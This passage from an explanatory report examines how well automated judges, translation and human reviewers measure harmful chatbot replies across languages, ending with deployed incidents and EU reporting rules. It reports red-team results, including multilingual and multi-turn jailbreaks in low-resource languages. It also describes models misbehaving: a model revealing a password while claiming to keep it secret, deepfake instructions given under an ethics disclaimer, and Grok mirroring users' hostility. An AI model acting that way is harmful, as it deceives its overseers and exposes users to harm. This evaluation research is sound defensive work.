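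The annotators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, jailbreaking prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. But both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

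The judge disagreed with the annotators on more than 5% of responses in six languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and annotators |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

This order doesn't follow how much text is available in each language. Japanese has far more than Swahili, yet the judge disagreed with people much more often in Japanese. The tests weren't the same in every language, though. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreements in every other language except English.

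The figures may also include disagreements about refusals, which don't affect the number of harmful responses. The French team found that the judge and annotators disagreed about acceptability 3% of the time, and about refusals in 8% of the responses to prompts other than jailbreaking attempts. The second figure is much closer to the 8.3% in the table. In the full breakdown the Japanese team published for 800 responses, the judge and annotators disagreed about acceptability 7.4% of the time and about refusals 19.9% of the time.

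Politeness could explain some of these disagreements. The models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which are four of the six languages with the most disagreement. In Farsi, the judge overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of the response.

### Warnings followed by harmful content

The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. It made a similar mistake when the caution came at the end. One model, asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission, gave step-by-step instructions and finished with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the response because it discussed ethics.

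In French, a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret.

The judge also made this mistake in English, so reading some languages poorly can't be the only cause. The mistake can still distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a judge misses every harmful response that contains a warning and catches all the others. If 10% of harmful English responses and 50% of harmful Malay ones contain a warning, the judge's recall is 90% in English and 50% in Malay, even if it reads both languages perfectly.

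Unclear instructions may have caused some of the disagreements. The Cantonese annotator understood the guidelines to allow a response that explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure, because the response included a warning. The annotator followed the guidelines but found allowing it questionable.

### Missed harm and false alarms

Missed harm and false alarms both raise a judge's disagreement rate, but they can cancel out in the total number of responses it marks as harmful. The disagreement rate therefore can't show whether a judge undercounts. Only the Japanese team published enough numbers to separate the two errors, and those numbers cover 400 responses from each model to the prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime.

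| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's recall | 51% | 37% |

The judge therefore counted about half of the unacceptable responses from Model 1 and just over a third of those from Model 2. It disagreed with people about acceptability less often for Model 2 (4.75% of responses, compared with 10% for Model 1), but only because Model 2 produced fewer unacceptable responses.

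The judge flagged none of the 689 acceptable responses, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and a rate that high would lead a company to overcount rare harms. The team didn't publish the same breakdown for English, so these results don't show that the judge missed more harmful responses in Japanese than in English.

Other teams described cases where the automated judge accepted unsafe responses and cases where it rejected acceptable ones, but didn't count them. The Farsi team found 21 prompts that got an acceptable response in English and an unacceptable one in Farsi. The judge accepted most of the Farsi responses, which were generally safe but included an unsafe detail, such as a suggestion to send secret defence information through a messaging app. It also rejected a Farsi story about a gunslinger with an Afghan name after accepting the English version, in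 which he had a Western name. In Swahili, the judge flagged some responses that people found acceptable, including an irrelevant answer about a hacked tax account.

### Limits of the joint test

The models often didn't answer in the language of the prompt. One replied in English to over 75% of the Telugu prompts. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. The disagreement rates therefore partly reflect how well the judge handled English responses.

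Annotators could also see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which probably made them agree with it more often. In Korean, reviewers sometimes reconsidered their verdicts after reading the judge's. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each.

The results come from a single run in each language, although the organisers had found similar results across repeated runs in English and Japanese. The two models date from 2024, so their safety results are weak evidence about current chatbots. A newer judge might also do better.

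### The follow-up test on AI agents

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test by the same network. The test gave AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. This time the organisers used two judges and kept their verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

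One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the first test, so a low rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. The change could be due to the different judges, the harder tasks or the separate annotation sheet.

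The two automated judges were usually more lenient than native speakers, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. A company that relied on the judges would probably undercount failures in most of these languages and overcount them in Mandarin. Not all of these failures were harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task.

### Toxicity in 28 languages

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, tested ten language models as judges of toxic text in 28 languages. Professional translators adapted about 1,000 English prompts, originally from Reddit, to each language and culture. The researchers also collected 50 to 100 prompts per language that were offensive in the local culture but contained no swearing. Three annotators per language then scored the texts for toxicity and seven specific harms, such as insults and violence.

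The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones. It is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, but its agreement with the annotators' majority view was 0.22 lower on average.

Every model agreed less with people in languages with less text, by up to about 10%. But the "low-resource" group was mostly languages such as Danish, Hebrew and Thai, which have far more text than Yoruba or Amharic. The drop could be larger in languages like those two.

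The models easily detected violence and sexual content but often missed bias and microaggressions, such as asking someone "where are you really from?" They also tended to give higher harm scores than people did. The share of harmless text they labelled harmful ranged from almost zero for Llama Guard to 40% for Gemma 2B.

Some of these problems did not show up in accuracy alone. Llama Guard matched the human labels more often than any other language model, but its kappa was second to last. Most of the labels fell into a single category, so a model could reach high accuracy by choosing that category almost every time.

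### Newer judges

More recent studies also find that agreement depends on the language. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers per language label 1,500 answers to harmful requests in six African languages. The labels were refusal, harmful answer and deflection. In a deflection, the model neither refused nor helped, often because it had misunderstood the request. The table shows how often each automated judge matched the native speakers' majority label.

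| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Nyanja | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The two newer judges agreed with native speakers more than GPT-4.1 did in every language except Swahili, but all three agreed with them least in Amharic. With about 250 answers per language, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The table also can't show whether the judges undercount harm, because mistaking a refusal for a deflection lowers agreement without changing the number of answers counted as harmful.

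*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reported a similar result for judges that decided whether a model had agreed to write misinformation. The judges matched people's labels over 85% of the time in most languages but did notably worse in Igbo.

Agreement was much better in *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which compared a judge with native speakers on whether answers were safe or unsafe and found a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Agreement was lower when the judge and annotators used more detailed scores. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covered more South Asian languages and used four labels, found an average kappa of 0.63 between GPT-4o and people. Many of the disagreements were about borderline answers. A judge may therefore be good enough to count safe and unsafe answers in Hindi, but these studies don't show whether it is good enough in Igbo.

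Researchers can also test a judge without human labels by giving it the same answer in several languages. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated English answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and had six judges assess every version. Most judges were fairly consistent about the safety of answers to requests involving violence or crime, but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave two versions of the same advice the same safety verdict only 80% of the time.

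A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong. GPT-4o mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the English advice unsafe. A company's estimate of how often this kind of advice is unsafe could depend far more on its choice of judge than on the language.

Despite these differences, researchers often don't check their judges in the languages they study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those reported no check of the judge.

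The same review and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) both cite a 2025 study by Fu and Liu, who found an average kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages. Consistency was even worse in low-resource languages, including for judges with multilingual training. The study tested general tasks such as translation and summarisation, so it doesn't show how often judges miss harm.

### When people disagree

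Native speakers are a better standard than an automated judge, but they make mistakes and disagree too. In the joint test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind when they saw the same response again. If a company uses one reviewer per language, it can't tell whether a difference between two languages comes from the chatbot or from a stricter reviewer.

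The French and English annotators, for example, read similar responses about how a "rogue agent" might disable copyright protection. The French annotator thought the response was detailed enough to be usable, but the English annotator didn't. The organisers estimated that over 80% of the differences between English and other languages came from the responses themselves, so less than 20% may have come from the annotators.

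Sometimes annotators disagree because the policy is unclear. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. If the policy doesn't cover such cases, two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions.

Local custom and law also affect what counts as harmful. De Wynter and colleagues point out that even a neutral question about a monarch's role could lead to an answer that offends readers in Thailand, where criticising the royal family can have legal consequences.

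In the joint test, the Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so supplying the text there would be harmless. In the UK, copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A company could therefore get different prevalence figures from the same responses, depending on which country's law its reviewers applied.

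## Auditing by translation

A company with no fluent reviewers for a language may try to check its chatbot by translation. It can translate an English test into that language, translate logged replies into English, or translate a text and back to see whether the meaning changed. These procedures measure different things, and translation errors can make the results too high or too low.

| Procedure | What it can estimate | Errors that lower the count | Errors that raise it |
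|---|---|---|---|
| Translating an English test | How often the model gives harmful answers to those requests | Garbled or softened requests, local harms missing from the test | Odd wording that gets past a refusal, offence added in translation |
| Translating logged replies into English | Prevalence in real traffic, if the company knows the error rates | Lost slurs and euphemisms, misread dialect or mixed scripts, refusals to translate | Harmless text that sounds harmful in English |
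| Translating back | How many translations keep their meaning | Throwing out slang and other text that is hard to translate | Accepting translations that add harm |

### Translating an English test

The company translates a set of harmful English requests, sends them to the model and has a judge model or a fluent reader mark the replies. This gives an attack success rate, which doesn't measure how common harmful outputs are in actual use.

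Software often mistranslates test prompts. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *LinguaSafe*, a safety test in 12 languages, partly by translating English prompts. They found errors in 71% of a Bengali sample and 36% of a Malay sample translated by a language model. Having a model check each translation and revise the poor ones helped cut the error rates to 12% and 3%.

Not every error removes the harm from a request. But if a model misread 36% of the requests and answered those harmlessly, a true attack success rate of 20% would be measured as about 13%. Mistranslation may also have confounded the Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues and Migone's study of 79 languages.

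The translating model may also refuse to translate the text or tone it down. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes this happening with SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers, so the SafetyBench team switched to Baidu Translate.

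Translation can also make a prompt look more toxic. *Aya Model* (2024) translated harmless English sentence openings into other languages and measured their toxicity. About 5% more of the openings counted as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. Word order may be one reason, since the first half of a Korean sentence can contain words that come in the second half in English. The toxicity scores may also be higher in some languages regardless of content.

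### Four languages and human translators

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Single translated requests rarely drew harmful replies. Only DeepSeek gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

Multi-turn conversations worked much better. The researchers first sent fixed conversations translated with Google Translate, then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

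| Language | Harmful, fixed conversations (range across models) | Harmful, fixed conversations (average) | Harmful, native speakers (average) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

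The paper's conclusion gives the increases as 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, but in its results they are about 12 and 13 percentage points, or 27% and 26% in relative terms.

The researchers conclude that poor machine translation, not stronger safeguards, had made the models look safer in isiXhosa and isiZulu. This is plausible, because the models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical replies in those two languages. But the comparison with native speakers is weak evidence for this conclusion. The English conversations needed no translation, yet the rate of harmful replies rose by 15.3 points when people took over, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. People could change their approach after each reply, which alone could explain the increases.

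The two averages also seem to cover different models. The averages for fixed conversations exactly fit 55 conversations with each of the seven models, but the native speakers used only three models, not including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the hardest to jailbreak.

Results also varied from person to person. The three isiXhosa speakers got harmful replies in 37% to 74% of their conversations, and the three isiZulu speakers in 29% to 79%. In both languages, at least one speaker got harmful replies less often than the machine translations did. Only one person tested Kiswahili.

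A better experiment would send the same models two translations of each message, one by a person and one by software. Any difference in the responses would then come from the translation.

### The same request in five languages

Even good translations of the same request can get different answers from a model. To build the M-ALERT test, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues translated about 15,000 English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish (*LLMs Lost in Translation*, 2024). Human reviewers accepted about 95% of the translations they sampled. Llama Guard 3 then rated the models' answers.

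Some of the largest gaps between languages were within a single type of harm, and English was not always the safer language. Llama 3.1 8B answered safely 55% of the time when asked to write propaganda in English and 97% of the time in German. The older Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to every English request about tax crime but to only 68% of the Italian ones.

Overall scores can hide these differences. QwQ-32B was about 97% safe in both English and German, but the safety verdicts on its answers in the two languages matched on only 94.7% of prompts. If 3% of answers are unsafe in each language, agreement can't fall much below 94%. So most of QwQ's unsafe answers in one language must have been to requests that it handled safely in the other. A company that fixed the English failures could leave most of the German ones in place.

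Friedrich and colleagues argue that the models, rather than the translations, cause most of the inconsistency, but one of their own examples leaves room for doubt. Llama 3.1 complied with an English request for "a fake news article about Donald Trump" but refused the German version. The German prompt used the phrase "gefälschten Artikel", which drops the word "news" and can mean a forged article. Llama 3.1 perhaps refused because this sounds more like a crime.

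Some mismatches probably also come from random variation in the answers, which an audit can measure by repeating and rewording the English prompts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) did this for guard models, where rewording the English text changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than random variation alone did. If translation changes many more verdicts than that, rewording alone is unlikely to be the cause.

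### Harms that an English test leaves out

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025), in *Qorǵau*, tested this in Kazakh and Russian. They translated a Chinese safety test by hand, through English, and replaced foreign names and events with local ones, which gave 2,724 questions in each language. Native speakers then wrote 1,062 questions about Kazakhstan and 597 about Russia. The Kazakh test left out the questions about Russia.

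The published counts give these rates of unsafe answers:

| Model | Russian, translated questions | Russian, local questions | Kazakh, translated questions | Kazakh, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.7% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 28.0% | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6% | 32.5% | 7.6% | 23.2% |
| YandexGPT | 7.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 10.2% |

A company that used only the translated questions would conclude that GPT-4o rarely gives unsafe answers in Russian. It could also choose the wrong model. Of the six models with published counts in Russian, YandexGPT, a Russian model, was the least safe on the translated questions and the safest on the local ones.

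The gap comes mostly from the subjects of the questions. The local questions are about politics, disputed history and social tensions, which may be harder to answer safely in any language. Bad translation isn't the cause, because people translated and adapted the questions carefully. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, also used separate criteria for the local questions. Its judgments matched people's on about 90% of answers in a sample, but it was also judging its own answers.

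The models often looked safer in Kazakh than in Russian. Goloburda and colleagues suspect that the models understood Kazakh poorly, as with Yoruba, but the Kazakh answers were harmless generalities rather than garbled text.

Many people in Kazakhstan mix Russian and Kazakh, so the researchers also wrote each of 500 questions in Russian, in Kazakh and in a mix of the two. Llama 3.1 70B gave 34 unsafe answers to the Russian versions, 50 to the Kazakh and 86 to the mixed. YandexGPT gave 42, 65 and 36. Testing each language separately would not have predicted either model's result on the mixed questions.

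*LinguaSafe* also contains text written by native speakers, which the team collected from forums and social media. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which translated prompts drew out less toxicity than native ones. Their main results don't test this, because they break down scores by language and type of harm but not by prompt source. The team used two guard models to pick out harmful native text, so the test may lack local harms that they miss.

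### How common native-authored tests are

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 tests, 27 of them about safety. Native speakers wrote or supplied all the data for only 8 of the 37. Two were entirely translated from English, two were entirely AI-generated, and the other 25 mixed these methods. Only 7 of the 27 safety tests focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability.

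Safety tests pay even less attention to slang and dialect. Eighteen of the 27 tests covered only the standard written form of each language. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, an Indonesian test on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave many more unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The test also covers seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism, that common Western lists leave out.

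Translated tests may also overstate how well classifiers perform. According to the review, 77% of PolyGuard's training data is machine-translated, so PolyGuard might do better on a machine-translated test than on what people actually write.

Native-authored tests are expensive and have faults of their own. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build, and in some languages it still has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech. About two-thirds of the people who wrote prompts for AraSafe, an Arabic test, came from Egypt.

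Mustafa and Wu say that native-authored tests consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. They cite LinguaSafe and IndoSafety, but LinguaSafe's main results can't support this claim. Qorǵau is better evidence, at least for local political subjects.

### Translating logged replies into English

To estimate how common harmful replies are, a company can use software to identify the language of each logged chatbot reply and translate it into English, then score the translation with its English classifier. This could work well if the English classifier is much better than the one for the original language.

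How well it works depends on what survives the translation. If a share *k* of harmful replies still read as harmful in English, and the classifier catches a share *r* of those, then

*recall of the whole process ≈ k × r*

If translation makes a share *a* of harmless replies look harmful, and the classifier's usual false positive rate is *f*, then

*false positive rate of the whole process ≈ a × r + (1 − a) × f*

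In the earlier example, 150 of 50,000 low-resource conversations were harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 0.3 found 45 of them. Suppose 80% of the harmful conversations are still recognizably harmful after translation, and the English classifier's recall on those is 0.9. The overall recall is then 0.72, and the company finds 108. If only a third were still recognizably harmful, translating the conversations first would be no better than classifying the originals.

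False positives could still inflate the estimate. If translation makes 0.5% of harmless conversations look harmful and *f* is 0.1%, the process flags about 274 harmless conversations. The company would count 382 harmful conversations in total, over two and a half times the true number. Reviewers need to read the originals, because about 224 of the 274 look harmful in translation, and reviewers who read only the English would probably keep most of the false positives.

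*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation software for 1,600 languages, calls these errors deleted toxicity and added toxicity. Its researchers measured only the added kind because, in their experience, users object to it more. Deleted toxicity matters at least as much to a company counting harmful replies, because it lowers the count and leaves nothing in the translation for a reviewer to notice.

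Slurs and euphemisms are likely to lose their meaning in translation. An English translation of the South-East Asian insult "banana" may mention only fruit. Mixed or romanised text is also at risk, because software may mistake romanised Hindi for English and leave it untranslated.

### Is it better to classify the original or the translation?

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared the two approaches on human-labeled toxic text in 17 languages, using four translation systems and eight open classifiers. The best combination of translation and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best classifier for the original text in 13 of 16 languages.

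The classifiers in that comparison had not been trained on data from the same source as the test. Seven languages also had a classifier that had been, and translation did better than it in only three of them. So translation is a reasonable choice for a company with no labelled data in a language, but it is often better to train a classifier on text from the same source as the text it will classify.

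The result of 13 out of 16 languages probably overstates translation's advantage. The researchers picked the best combination for each language after seeing the results, and translation gave them many more options. In Kannada, for example, only one of the eight classifiers could process the original text. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

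Translation helped less in languages with less text and worse translations. This makes it less useful for languages such as Amharic or Burmese, where a company is most likely to lack a good classifier. Language models also sometimes refused to translate toxic text. Extra training on translation reduced the refusals but could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages. Using a language model to judge the translated text didn't help much either, since ordinary classifiers did better in six of seven low-resource languages.

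The study measured AUC, so it doesn't show how many harmful replies a company would still miss at the threshold it uses for English.

The choice of threshold matters because translation can shift all the scores. *From One to Many* (2024) cites earlier work in which Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, gave Portuguese comments lower scores after translation into English. It also translated 50 toxic English sentences into Portuguese, and 34 scored higher in Portuguese than in English. A company that keeps the same threshold could therefore count fewer comments as toxic after translation, and without labels from Portuguese speakers it couldn't tell whether the lower count was more accurate.

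### Translating back

In back-translation, software translates an English prompt into another language, such as isiXhosa, and then back into English. The company compares the result with the original, often using an automatic score. This comparison estimates how many translations keep their meaning, but not how often the model produces harmful outputs.

Checking a translation by translating it back into English can miss mistakes. If the software always uses the same wrong word for an English one, it may turn that word back into the right English. A good translation can also get a low score because it comes back in different words. This is especially likely with BLEU, a score that counts exact matches of words and phrases.

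*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* used back-translation to choose its prompts. A prompt had to score well above the average for its language on three measures, and only 55 of 537 multi-turn conversations passed. The average differed between languages, so a BLEU score of about 0.60 was enough in isiXhosa, even though the typical Afrikaans translation scored 0.67. The isiXhosa prompts that passed may have been translated less accurately than many Afrikaans prompts that failed, which could help explain the nonsensical replies.

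A strict filter also changes what the test measures. Plain, formal sentences are likely to survive the round trip, but slang, insults and wordplay often won't. A company that discards the failures may test only the requests its model handles best. Filtering logged replies this way would be worse, because the discarded replies are part of the traffic the company is trying to measure.

### What developers recommend and report

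The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 covers tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It advises developers not to rely only on machine-translated English tests, because these can drift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. It recommends writing tests directly in each language, checking automated judges separately in each language, and reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and how much the raters disagreed.

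The brief suggests testing the model and the finished product separately, since a failure in a language other than English could come from the model, the classifiers around it or both. It also warns that using more translators and translation services creates more ways for dangerous test questions to leak. The brief doesn't report how many of the Forum's members follow these recommendations.

Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still combines all the languages tested in its results for single messages about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.34% of the risky messages. If those messages were split equally among seven languages, the same average could result from 99.9% in six languages and 96% in the seventh. The combined score wouldn't reveal that harmful replies were 40 times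 as common in the seventh language.

### What a translation audit needs

Before a company trusts a translated test, fluent speakers should check that each request still asks for the same harmful thing. They should also write new requests, including some in the slang, dialects and mixed scripts that people use. The company should keep the wording fixed when it compares languages, make each request several times, and run reworded English versions as a control. It should count nonsensical answers separately from refusals.

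For translated logs, the company needs to measure the recall and false positive rate of the whole process in each language, not just of the English classifier. Fluent readers have to label replies in the original language, including unflagged ones. If a translation is refused or fails, the original reply should go to those readers, because a classifier that sees only an error message will probably mark the reply as harmless.

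The recall estimate is also less certain when fewer replies are labelled. If the process catches 72 of 100 harmful replies, its true recall could plausibly be from 63% to 80%. Even with no false positives, a count of 108 would then correspond to roughly 135 to 170 harmful conversations. A company that can't find fluent readers can still use translation to look for harmful replies, but it shouldn't report the number it finds as the prevalence.

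## Records and cases from deployed systems

Tests on prepared texts can't show how much harm a company misses in practice, and there is little public evidence from live chatbots. Much more is known about social media, where companies, regulators and human rights groups have studied the moderation of people's posts for years.

### What developers have disclosed about chatbots

Anthropic's 2024 Clio paper describes what the company's classifiers missed in real chatbot traffic, which few developers have reported. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, but Tamkin and colleagues didn't name the languages or give a miss rate, so the cause is unclear.

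The classifiers may have worked poorly in some languages, or they may have classified translation as harmless in any language. They also missed many conversations in groups unrelated to translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A missed conversation didn't necessarily contain a harmful reply, because Claude may have refused the request.

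The paper gives accuracy by language, but for a different task. The team had Claude write 19,476 harmless conversations in 15 languages, then measured how well Clio sorted them into 20 topics, such as financial planning. Accuracy was 95.4% in English, 93.9% in Arabic, 93.5% in Turkish and 92.7% in Georgian. The gap between English and Georgian is small but probably too large to be due to chance.

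These figures provide little evidence about detecting harm. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of invented conversations, which were about harmful topics. People also checked Claude's concern ratings on 200 conversations and mostly agreed with them. The team didn't break down either result by language. None of the 15 languages was as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Burmese.

Anthropic could probably calculate flag rates by language, since its Clio system tags conversations by language and can display classifier results alongside, but it hasn't published them. As of December 2026, no major developer appears to have published what share of its chatbot's live outputs in each language is harmful.

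Developers publish some counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports that the company made to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. This number depends on what OpenAI detected, and it can't be turned into a rate of harmful replies.

Researchers outside the companies have measured toxicity in chats that users made public, but they too tend to group the results by product. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool and found that 3.2% of chatbot turns in their collection were toxic, compared with 5.18% in WildChat. Different mixes of languages could explain part of that difference.

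### Grok's public replies

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is easier to study because it answers publicly on the social network X. For *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%.

The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, because X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. Three people read all 366 flagged replies, but the team doesn't describe a similar check of unflagged ones, so nobody knows how many Detoxify missed. Detoxify's multilingual model was trained on seven languages, including English and Turkish but not Arabic or Japanese. The main results aren't split by language.

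Some of the flagged replies were fairly harmless. In one case, a user asked Grok to translate a message about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. A reviewer applying a policy against harmful content might not flag that reply, which would lower the count.

Detoxify flagged no threats or attacks on people's identity in the whole period, which included the days in July 2025 when Grok praised Adolf Hitler. X's deletions could explain this, and so could sampling, because in July the team was collecting only about 150 conversations for every six hours.

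### Grok's insults in Turkish

In a separate incident that same week, Grok replied in Turkish to questions about political and religious figures with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. According to The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025), the pro-government channel A Haber reported the replies, which included insults to Erdoğan's late mother.

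Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court ordered a block. Bianet described it as a nationwide ban on Grok, while The New Arab's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan* described it as a block on some of Grok's content. A minister said Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul, said the authorities had based the case on about 50 posts.

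xAI blamed a faulty update. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and lasted 16 hours. In Turkey that was from about 9 a.m. on 8 July until 1 a.m. the next day. The update had brought back old instructions, and Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the ones xAI held responsible. One told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. xAI concluded that such instructions had made Grok copy the hostility of the posts it was answering.

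xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. It didn't explain how, but Grok's account credited X's millions of users with helping the company identify problems quickly. Neither statement said how many replies were harmful or in which languages.

The 50 posts were grounds for a court order, so they aren't an estimate of how often Grok insulted anyone. Turkish law also makes insulting the president a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. A developer whose policy allowed rude remarks about politicians would have counted fewer harmful replies than the prosecutor did.

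Grok's harmful Turkish replies came to light without any measurement by the developer because they were public, many people could read them, and the press and prosecutors took an interest. Few outsiders would have known if a chatbot had insulted people in private conversations in Kazakh. The case doesn't show that Grok was worse in Turkish than in English, or that a classifier missed the Turkish replies.

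A general sample of traffic could easily have missed it. At their July sampling rate, Migliarini and colleagues would have collected about 400 conversations in the 16 hours. If 5% of those were in Turkish, that would be about 20 conversations.

### What EU law requires by language

For people's posts, the European Union requires figures by language. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets extra duties for very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year they must report:

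- how many people moderate content in each official EU language
- the qualifications and linguistic expertise of those people, and the training and support they get
- how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language.

The EU's 24 official languages include some with few speakers, such as Maltese and Irish, but not Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak. A company could therefore comply fully without reporting anything about how it handles posts in those three languages.

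These rules may soon apply to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties that start by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

It is unclear whether the language rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) cover search engines. The text of the act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, mentions only very large platforms, but the European Commission says that search engines must also report on their moderators' linguistic expertise. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT is covered by its designation under the act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation applies to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many ChatGPT conversations never search the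 web, and whether the designation covers them is unsettled.

The Commission gives newly designated services six months to publish their first full report, so OpenAI's is due by the end of February 2027. OpenAI published its *Transparency Report 2025* under the act's general rules, which don't require figures by language. A full report would describe how OpenAI moderates content, but wouldn't have to include how often ChatGPT produces harmful replies in Polish or Greek.

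### The first standardised reports

Platforms used to publish these figures in their own formats. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented the template as a way to make companies easier to compare.

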